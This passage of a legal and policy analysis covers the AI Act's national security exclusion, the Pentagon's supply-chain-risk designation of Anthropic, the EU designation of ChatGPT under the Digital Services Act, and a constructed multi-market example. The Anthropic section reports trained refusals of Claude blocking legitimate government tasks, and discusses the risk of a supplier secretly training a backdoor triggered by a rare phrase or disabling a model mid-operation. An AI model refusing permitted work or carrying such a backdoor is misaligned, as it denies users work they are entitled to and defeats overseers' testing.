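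The Act does not define national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of phone and internet data, the Court of Justice linked the term to threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, and distinguished these from other serious crime. It also held that a government can't avoid EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. That case concerned duties on private telecoms companies under a different law, and Article 2(3) may be harder to challenge because it expressly includes private bodies. Even so, a government would find it hard to defend classifying routine border checks as national security.

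The third situation in recital 24 can put duties on someone who is poorly placed to perform them. A police force that borrows an army's image-analysis system has to make it comply with the Act, although the force neither built the system nor chose the data. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool has much the same problem, but for the police the technical documents may also be classified.

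### Models as well as systems?

The exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI *systems*, while developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act's chapter on those models. A developer that sells its model across the EU has these duties even if an army is one of its customers.

The harder case is a model that a company trains for a defence ministry and supplies to nobody else. On a literal reading, the exclusion doesn't cover it. Article 2's exemption for scientific research supports that reading because it mentions both "AI systems" and "AI models", which suggests that the drafters would have mentioned models in the exclusion if they had meant to exempt them.

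It would be odd, though, to exempt the ministry's finished system and still let the AI Office demand documents about the secret model inside it. The ministry could rely on the opening words of Article 2(3), which preserve the member states' powers over national security without distinguishing systems from models. That argument would probably protect the ministry's own secrets, but it is less certain to free the company from every duty as a developer. If the ministry trained the model itself and never supplied it to anyone, those duties might not apply at all, because they begin when a developer places a model on the market.

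The same question doesn't arise under US policy, because OMB's rules apply to agencies, not developers. While an agency uses a model in a national security system, the model is exempt along with the rest of the system.

### The case for an exemption

Secrecy is the most obvious reason to exempt national security. Foreign governments would learn whom an agency listens to if a public inventory named the languages it translates with AI. An enemy could learn from detailed test results how to fool a targeting system.

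Another reason for the exemptions is that civilian rules could interfere with military command. OMB requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that fails its requirements, and if that rule covered national security systems, a general might have to stop using one in the middle of an operation. Recital 24 adds a related reason, that international law is better suited than product regulation to governing the use of AI in lethal force. Trump's memorandum says earlier administrations slowed the military's adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy".

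The EU also has a constitutional reason for its exemption. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so EU legislators could not have chosen to regulate intelligence services as they regulate consumer products.

Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish details but a much weaker reason not to test. The 2024 framework required tests and inventories while keeping the sensitive parts inside the government. It also allowed waivers to address the problem of command, and the president issued it, so it hardly interfered with presidential authority. The constitutional argument explains why the EU left national security to its member states. Recital 24 of the AI Act refers to the national rules that apply to these activities, but the Act does not require governments to have any such rules for AI.

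Civil-liberties groups also worry about people who can't find out that AI was used in a decision about them. A rejected job applicant in the EU can ask the employer for the personal data it holds on them, and may learn that a chatbot ranked them. If an intelligence agency wrongly labels someone a threat, that person may lose a job or a visa without learning why. Testing AI before use matters more in such cases, because the person affected is unlikely to discover the mistake afterwards.

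General-purpose models make the worry about surveillance more serious. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) connects the memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance to long-running concerns about how agencies collect and analyse data. Much of the old protection was practical, because an agency might lawfully hold millions of messages but have too few analysts to read them. A model can read them all, and a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't restrict an agency that already had the legal right to read them.

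## Supply-chain-risk law applied to a model supplier

The definition of a national security system also limits one of the Pentagon's powers to shut out suppliers. Under section 3252 of title 10, the Secretary of Defense can exclude a company from supplying these systems if its products pose a "supply chain risk". A later law, section 4713 of title 41, gives the head of every executive agency a similar power over a wider range of technology. Congress wrote both laws to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems.

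In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the general-purpose model Claude, a supply chain risk under two laws after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use the model. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results, though each ruled on a different statute.

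### Two laws about sabotage

Section 3252 began as part of the defence authorisation act for 2011. Senators worried that suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code into military networks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

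Under section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a supply chain risk exists if an adversary might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an "unwanted function" to it, or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on it or degrade it. Section 4713 of Title 41, which Congress passed in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a similar but looser definition.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
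|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The secretaries of defense, the army, the navy and the air force | The head of any executive agency |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage the article, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
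| What it protects | National security systems, and information technology bought for them | Information technology and telecoms in general, including products that merely contain some, and the processing of controlled unclassified information |
| Which purchases | Those with a requirement or scoring factor on supply chain risk | Those, and purchases where the agency weighs this risk in deciding whether a supplier is responsible |
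| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |

Under section 3252, an official can reject the company's bid or bar a contractor from using it as a subcontractor. The official must first determine in writing that this is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and must explain the decision to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* sets similar conditions for section 4713, with an exception for urgent national security interests. Under section 4713, the company normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the agency acts.

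### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

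That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI would change what surveillance could do.

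On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use. The designation would be based on Claude being a danger to national security, whereas using the Act would be based on Claude being essential. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

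The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on social media that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received letters announcing them on 4 March, but did not see the determinations until after it had sued. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

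On 9 March, Anthropic (2026) challenged the section 3252 designation in California and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, because cases under the two statutes go to different courts.

### Is a limit on use a kind of sabotage?

The Pentagon's argument begins with who should make military decisions, because a commander can't plan an operation around a tool if its supplier may object halfway through. Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military's operational decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the California court that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

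Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the one in question. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic reads the law to mean that a company does not commit sabotage when it states its terms openly and loses the contract if the customer dislikes them.

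Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, agreed and read section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also found that Anthropic could not technically enforce the limits in the Pentagon's version of Claude or see how the Pentagon used it.

Refusals that a developer trains into a model are closer to what the statutes describe, because they can stop the software from working when someone needs it. In the section 4713 case, the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin discussed one such incident from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked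 with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

A router has a specification, so a hidden instruction to copy its traffic to another country is plainly an "unwanted function". A general-purpose model has no specification that lists everything it should do, so a developer may consider a refusal a safety feature while its customer considers it a defect. If every such disagreement were a supply chain risk, any developer that trained its model to refuse some requests could qualify as one, because an agency might later want to make one of those requests.

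### The power to change a model

Michael also warned in the 2 March risk assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, which would be sabotage on any reading of the term. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't access, change or shut down that copy. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before anyone uses it.

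By the time of the final ruling in California, the government had changed its argument and relied on the risk that Anthropic would "poison" a future version of its model by secretly training it to behave badly in some circumstances. That risk fits the statutory definition much better, and testing may not rule it out, because a model could pass thousands of tests and still misbehave in response to a rare phrase that no tester tried. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

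Every large model has this problem. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular. Trust matters more when a buyer can't fully inspect a product, and both statutes let officials act on a risk before any harm happens. But a public refusal is weak evidence that a company would secretly sabotage its software, because a company planning to do that would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet.

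The Pentagon's conduct also suggested it was less worried than it said. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Distrust of a supplier is a good reason to buy from another, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. Lin answered that existing rules on barring contractors appeared to cover subcontractors too, and that nothing in the record explained why those rules were inadequate.

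### What the courts decided

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 and that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that anyone had considered them. The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to provide the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead. Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She rejected a separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

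The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government and on 8 April refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude into the Pentagon's information systems posed a risk covered by section 4713.

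Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic fell outside the definition. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that it fell *within* the definition, but has probably dropped a "not".)

The statutes' wording explains part of the disagreement between the two courts. One statute requires an adversary, and it is hard to call a supplier that for insisting on a contract term. Section 4713 covers "any person", which certainly includes a supplier, and its phrase "otherwise manipulate" sounds less sinister than the other statute's "otherwise subvert". Even so, section 4713 lists manipulation alongside sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, which suggests that Congress had wrongdoing in mind. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts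 of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it meant to address.

The courts disagreed about the Constitution for reasons that the wording doesn't explain. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. The D.C. Circuit also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest its exclusion.

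On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, Axios reported in August that the government was expected to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

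For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under section 4713, but it can't rely on the section 3252 designation or enforce Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Neither court has decided whether an equally opaque model from a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" would also be a supply chain risk.

### A contractor's other uses

Hegseth's announcement went far beyond either statute. Suppose a company makes radar software for a military command system and also sells scheduling software to civilian airports. It might use Claude in several ways:

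| Use of Claude | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Hegseth's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the radar software | Covered | Covered | Forbidden |
| Helping engineers write the radar code | Probably not covered, unless the contract requires it | Possibly covered, especially if Claude handles controlled government information | Forbidden |
| Answering staff questions about holidays | Not covered | Probably not covered | Forbidden |
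| Built into the airport software | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

The second row is uncertain because of how the procurement rules define information technology. For section 3252, they include equipment a contractor uses if the contract requires it, or requires significant use of it in doing the work, but exclude equipment the contractor acquires incidentally. Section 4713 is broader because the U.S. Code lists products and services with "embedded or incidental information technology" among the covered articles. Both laws apply only to particular government purchases, so neither covers the airport software.

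The government conceded in California that no statute authorised a ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and Judge Lin ruled the ban unlawful. As reported, the D.C. Circuit's decision doesn't revive the ban, because that court considered the integration of Claude into the Pentagon's own information systems by the Pentagon or its contractors.

In practice, a contractor may still find it safer to give up Claude altogether. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to assess whether to stop using it. A manufacturer can keep a faulty component out of military products fairly easily by checking the parts list, but it is much harder to show that no engineer used Claude to draft a function or check a calculation. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear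 guidance on work that Claude had already helped to produce. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the FDA.

### The June memorandum's contract rules

Trump's memorandum on national security AI, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), deals with much the same problem through contracts. It bans suppliers from being able to switch off, degrade, prevent the use of, or secretly alter AI that a mission depends on. An agency can apply this ban to every supplier without first deciding that one of them is an adversary.

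Lin found that Anthropic could not access or change a model after delivery, which would mean it already complied with the rule. It is less clear whether a usage limit would break the rule. A contract clause against mass surveillance gives the supplier a legal right, but not the *capability*, to stop anyone from using a copy on the Pentagon's own servers that way. Trained refusals are harder to classify, because the supplier builds them in before delivery and the government can test for them. The demand that suppliers accept all lawful uses came from Hegseth's January instructions for Pentagon contracts, not from the memorandum.

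The penalties are also narrower than Hegseth's ban. Officials must end a repeat offender's contracts as far as the law allows, including those under which it is a subcontractor. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. These provisions don't restrict a contractor's work for civilian customers.

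Trump also told defence and intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing processes by 3 October 2026 so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from multiple vendors. An agency with several suppliers can reject one company's terms without losing access to AI, which makes it harder to justify a supply-chain designation as the least intrusive option. But a second supplier helps only if the agency can switch to it, and a team that has built its prompts, tests and software around one model may need months to do so, even when the contract lets it leave at once.

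## Search engines and online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines that reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, as a very large online search engine. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under these duties. People also use ChatGPT to write essays, translate letters and talk through their problems, and it is unclear how much of that the designation covers.

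### What the DSA regulates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies only to "intermediary services", which mostly carry or store other people's information. Article 3 lists three kinds:

- A **mere conduit** transmits information over a network or provides access to one, as an internet provider does.
- A **caching** service stores information temporarily to make its transmission more efficient.
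- A **hosting** service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request.

An online platform is a hosting service that also makes users' information available to the public at their request. Social networks are the usual example. The definition leaves out minor, purely ancillary features, such as the comments section of an online newspaper.

An online search engine is an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language, by entering a query on any subject. It can return the results in any format.

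The threshold of 45 million users is about 10% of the EU's population, and the count is a monthly average over six months. A platform must count everyone who posts or sees the information it hosts. A search engine counts only people who submit a query and see "information indexed and presented" in response. The European Parliament and Council also require a separate count for each service. If a company offers several services, the rules apply only to those that meet a definition.

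### Three kinds of chatbot

A chatbot that answers only from its model's weights is hard to classify. It probably hosts the files users upload and the conversations it saves for them. But the answers come from the company's own model, and only the person who asked sees them, so it isn't a platform. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, thought ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the three kinds of intermediary service.

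A chatbot without web access is probably not a search engine, even though its developer trained it on much of the web. An ordinary search engine also visits websites before anyone asks a question, but it builds an index of pages and looks up each query there. A model's weights contain no such index, and the model often can't identify the page that an answer came from. Mast (2026) comes close to the opposite view in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*. He considers chatbots a kind of search engine insofar as they comb the web at various stages of development and use what they find in their answers. Read literally, that would include collecting training data.

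A chatbot with web search can qualify as a search engine under the DSA, because it takes a query on any subject, searches the open web and returns an answer based on what it finds. The DSA allows results in any format, so a paragraph of text can count as well as a list of links. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this reading with the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single output. The 2024 recital cannot amend the DSA, which dates from 2022, but it shows that legislators had already considered this case.

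Barata's objection remains, since a search engine must still be an intermediary service. Recital 28 of the DSA lists search engines among the services that may qualify, but doesn't specify which of the three kinds of intermediary service they are. Mast notes that conventional search engines were already a special case in a law designed for services that distribute other people's content. If being a special case were enough to exclude ChatGPT, it might also exclude Google Search.

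A chatbot can also become a platform if it has a public gallery where users post the pictures they have generated, because the company then stores each picture and shows it to the public at the user's request. Sending a picture privately to a friend doesn't count as showing it to the public. The exception for ancillary features might cover a small gallery, but only if the gallery technically can't be used without the chatbot and the company didn't combine the two to avoid the rules.

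| What the chatbot does | Search engine? | Online platform? | Who counts towards 45 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only from its weights | Probably not | No | Nobody |
| Searches the open web | Yes | No | People who see the results of a search |
| Searches one company's help pages | No | No | Nobody |
| Shows users' pictures in a public gallery | Not because of the gallery | Yes, unless the gallery is ancillary | People who post or view pictures |

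### Counting only the people who search

OpenAI publishes a user figure for "ChatGPT search" but none for ChatGPT as a whole. Search Engine Land reported that the figure rose from 11.2 million in one six-month period to 41.3 million, just below the threshold, in the next, which ended on 31 March 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. By April 2026, the figure was around 159 million, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). The latest figure, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, is about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

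In early 2025, the official count put ChatGPT search at 41.3 million monthly users in the EU, below the threshold of 45 million. Counting everyone who used ChatGPT would almost certainly have put it over the threshold, since that required only another 3.7 million people who used ChatGPT but not its search feature in a typical month.

ChatGPT has since grown so much that both methods give the same result, but the choice of method could still matter for its competitors. If only users who see search results are counted, a chatbot with 60 million users in the EU, 30 million of whom see them, would stay below the threshold. Another with 46 million users, all of whom search, would be above it despite having fewer users.

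If the model decides when to search, the company can also lower the number of search users by designing it to search less often. The count doesn't measure how much people use search either, because one search a month is enough for a person to be counted. Someone who asks a hundred questions and gets one answer from the web counts the same as someone who searches every day.

The EU's General Court considered a similar problem in September 2025, when it upheld the designation of Zalando, a German fashion retailer. Zalando sells its own clothes and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform. It couldn't identify which of its more than 83 million users had seen information from the other sellers, so the court held that the Commission was entitled to count them all. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that kept no separate record of searches might have to count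 every user. OpenAI can avoid this because it counts its search users separately.

### Why the Commission chose "search engine"

OpenAI's user figures passed the threshold ten months before the designation, so the number of users did not delay it. While the Commission was still deciding, its spokesman told reporters that large language models could fall under the DSA but needed analysis on a "case-by-case basis", according to GDN Online.

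In its statement, quoted by Pinsent Masons, the Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web. It concludes that this makes ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and brings it within the DSA's definition of a search engine. The full decision was not public when Mast commented two days later. He considered the classification defensible, partly because many people use chatbots as search engines. He expected other chatbots with similar functions to follow once they had enough users.

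The Commission might instead have called ChatGPT a platform. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this would have helped OpenAI, because platforms generally aren't liable for content that their users upload (a protection called "safe harbour"). Calling a chatbot a platform would imply that its answers are someone else's material.

That risk was probably smaller than Stan suggests. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a hosting company is exempt from liability only for information that a user provided, and only if it acts quickly once it knows the content is illegal. Recital 18 excludes the company's own information from this exemption. A court could therefore have held OpenAI liable for ChatGPT's answers even if the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a platform. The stronger reason not to label ChatGPT a platform is that most conversations with it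 are private.

The search-engine label may have benefits too. Search Engine Journal reports that, under a July 2026 decision applying the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies, chatbots can qualify for access to Google's search data if they meet that law's definition of a search engine. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission could one day also designate ChatGPT as a "gatekeeper" under the same law, which would bring further duties.

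### Duties designed for other people's content

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company must assess and reduce risks including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also undergo annual independent audits and give researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

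Some of these duties suit a chatbot well. The risk assessment covers media pluralism, so Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers. OpenAI has begun selling advertising in ChatGPT in Europe, and will also have to publish a searchable record of the adverts.

Other duties are harder to transfer. The DSA defines content moderation as action against information that *users* provide. This covers a social network deleting a post, but when a model declines to write the same text, there is no user's post to delete. Barata writes in Tech Policy Press that a platform's content policy consists largely of written rules, while developers put some of a chatbot's policies into effect through technical design. An auditor can compare a platform's decisions with its rules, but would have to test a chatbot to learn what rules it follows in practice.

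Researchers may face a similar difficulty. The DSA gives them a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, which on a social network includes millions of posts. ChatGPT's conversations are private, so there is much less to collect. Vetted researchers can request non-public data, but they will need a way to study conversations without identifying the people who had them.

### If only the search feature counts

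The Commission's announcement names ChatGPT as a whole, but the user figures and the legal reasoning concern search. According to MLex, a cross-party group of Members of the European Parliament had asked before the designation whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes a likely gap in the DSA's coverage. If someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the answer should fall under the DSA. If the same person discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for, the conversation may not, even though it could contain misinformation.

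Search results can be difficult to separate from a model's other answers within one conversation. Suppose ChatGPT searches the web and lists five election candidates. The user then asks which candidate is closest to their own views, and the model answers from the pages it has already found. Next, the user asks about a party's history, and the model answers from its weights. The first answer is a search result and the third isn't, but the second could be classified either way, and the user may not notice any difference between them.

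Some of the chatbot uses that worry people most don't involve search. A lonely teenager, for example, can become dependent on a chatbot that never opens a web page. The DSA's recitals mention designs that may cause addictive behaviour, so OpenAI would have to assess this risk if the duties cover the whole product. If they cover only search, the company could argue that the risk arises outside it.

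Vermeulen and Lemoine make two arguments for wider coverage. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function may be such a system. Even if it isn't, they argue, an assessment of search has to consider how the model was trained and how it selects information. The second argument is sound but limited. It would let the Commission examine the model's tendency to invent facts, for instance, but not necessarily how users form attachments to it.

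The main precedent for covering only part of a service is Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking and not for its private messages. But Snapchat's messages come from other users, and the DSA expressly excludes private messaging from its definition of a platform. ChatGPT's search and chat functions share a model and a text box, so it would be reasonable to treat chat as a related system, though the Commission will have to defend that position if OpenAI disputes it.

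### Recital 118 and the AI Act

ChatGPT is now subject to both the DSA's risk rules and the AI Act's rules on systemic risks from the most capable models. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to limit the duplication for models that are part of a designated platform or search engine. These models come under the DSA's risk management, and the corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge and are identified in the model.

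The two assessments overlap only partly. A model that helps users plan cyberattacks is a concern under both laws, because the DSA covers public security. A search function that repeats a false closing time for polling stations is a DSA risk, but it hardly depends on the advanced capabilities that the AI Act's model rules target. Mast suggests that the AI Act could address risks in the model while the DSA addresses the service as people use it. This division is sensible, but companies can't yet rely on it. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act and may conflict with it.

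The presumption also causes problems when a model has several uses. OpenAI sells other companies access to its models, so the same weights may run in ChatGPT and in a bank's software. An assessment of ChatGPT's risks to elections is of little use for judging the bank's software. If a designated search engine runs on another developer's model, the search company does the DSA assessment. It would be odd to presume that the developer had fulfilled its own duties because a customer had assessed a different product.

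A narrow designation would make this worse. If OpenAI assessed only search under the DSA and then relied on the presumption under the AI Act, conversation might not be assessed under either law. The exception for risks outside the DSA should prevent that, provided someone identifies those risks. The presumption is also in a recital, which isn't binding, so the AI Office could insist on a full assessment of the model. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also enforces the DSA against the largest services, so it is at least well placed to compare the two assessments.

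### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has similar categories and a similar gap. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) describes chatbots as in a grey zone under both laws.

Ofcom, the UK regulator, explained how it interprets the Act in an open letter in November 2024. The Act covers a chatbot service if users can share generated content with each other or create chatbots for others to use. It also covers chatbots that search more than one website or database, or that can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act.

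The British search test is broader than the EU's. A medical chatbot that searches ten selected websites is a search service in the UK, but not in the EU, where a search engine has to cover, in principle, the whole web. The basic British duties also apply regardless of how many users a service has.

The gap became a political issue in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could investigate X, the social network where users shared the images. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. The standalone service used the same model and could make the same images, but it had no other users to see them.

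Later that month, the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would bring all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. This would remove the need to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine or lets users share content, at least for illegal images. The duties wouldn't cover conversations that make a teenager dependent on a chatbot, because those are usually legal.

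## One model under every test

A company that sells one general-purpose model in several markets can face all the borrowed tests at once. The following example is constructed. A supplier has trained a model capable enough to fall under the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, and sells it in both the EU and the US:

- Consumers use it as a chatbot with a health feature, which the supplier advertises as a way to "get more from your doctor's appointment".
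- A hospital software firm reaches it through an interface and has built a tool that reads doctors' notes and suggests diagnoses, with sources.
- The electricity distributor of a capital city uses it as a control-room assistant that looks for anomalies in grid data and recommends which lines to switch off. In the EU version, the government has designated this distributor as a critical entity.
- A rural distributor without that status uses the same assistant.
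- A civilian benefits office uses it to sort disability claims by how likely they are to qualify.
- A military intelligence unit runs its own copy to summarise intercepted messages.

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the results would be:

| Use | Deciding test | EU | US | Who has the duties | Smallest change that flips the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with health feature | What the supplier says the feature is for | Not a device, and not high-risk on health grounds | Unsettled: the FDA leaves it alone, but known use could count as intent | The supplier, which has few | An advert that promises to explain symptoms |
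| Hospital tool | EU: medical purpose. US: whether doctors can check the basis | Device in class IIa or higher, and high-risk | Probably not a device | The hospital software firm | EU: the tool only transcribes. US: the tool also reads scans |
| Assistant at the capital's distributor | Designation, and whether the assistant is a safety component | Unsettled | No binding federal AI rule | EU: mainly the supplier | Planners read the output later, instead of operators reading it now |
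| Assistant at the rural distributor | Designation | Not high-risk under the draft guidelines | No binding federal AI rule | The distributor, under general safety and security law | A letter from the government |
| Benefits office | EU: listed use. US: high-impact use by an agency | High-risk | Probably high-impact, so M-25-21's precautions apply | EU: mainly the supplier. US: the office | EU: the assistant only checks that forms are complete. US: the office joins a platform used for intelligence (disputed) |
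| Intelligence unit | EU: purpose of the use. US: status of the computer system | Exempt | Exempt from M-25-21 | The unit, under military rules | EU: the unit uses it for payroll. US: the unit moves a task to an ordinary system |

### The results that surprise

The hospital tool is a high-risk medical device in the EU and probably not a device at all in the US. The two laws treat the doctor who reads the output in opposite ways. Congress saw the doctor as a safeguard and excluded software whose recommendations a doctor can check, whereas the EU's Rule 11 puts software in a higher class because a doctor relies on it.

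Patients without a doctor get the least protection from either law. If someone asks the chatbot about chest pain, no device rule applies in the EU and the FDA is unlikely to act, although the hospital tool might give a trained reader the same answer. Suppose 40 million people in the EU see the chatbot's search results each month. With another five million, it would be eligible for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties, which include assessing risks to public health, but it still wouldn't be a medical device.

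At the capital's distributor, whether the assistant is high-risk may depend on who reads its output and when. The European Commission classes one grid-anomaly detector as high-risk but finds that another, whose output is used as a basis for future improvements, has no direct safety function. Sending the same output to the planning department instead of the control room could therefore take the assistant out of the high-risk category. But one of the Commission's reasons for excluding the second detector is that a human operator checks the anomalies, which would presumably happen in the control room too.

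Designation also changes who supervises the assistant. In the capital, a national authority would supervise it if it is a safety component, because the AI Office's power over systems built on a supplier's own model has an exception for infrastructure. The AI Office would supervise the identical assistant in the countryside, but would have very few duties to enforce there.

The intelligence unit is exempt in both places, but only the American exemption would also cover payroll work on the same classified system. The American benefits office could therefore try to become exempt by sharing a platform with intelligence staff, though this would probably fail.

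### A faulty update

Suppose the supplier updates the model, and the new version tends to skip the last page of a long document. The supplier tested it mostly on shorter documents, so nobody notices.

EU rules might not catch the flaw before release. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and dates from 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code requires a comprehensive risk management process before a significant update to a model with systemic risk. But the supplier might reasonably consider this update routine. Even if it didn't, the process concerns systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks, not whether a model reads to the end of a patient's notes.

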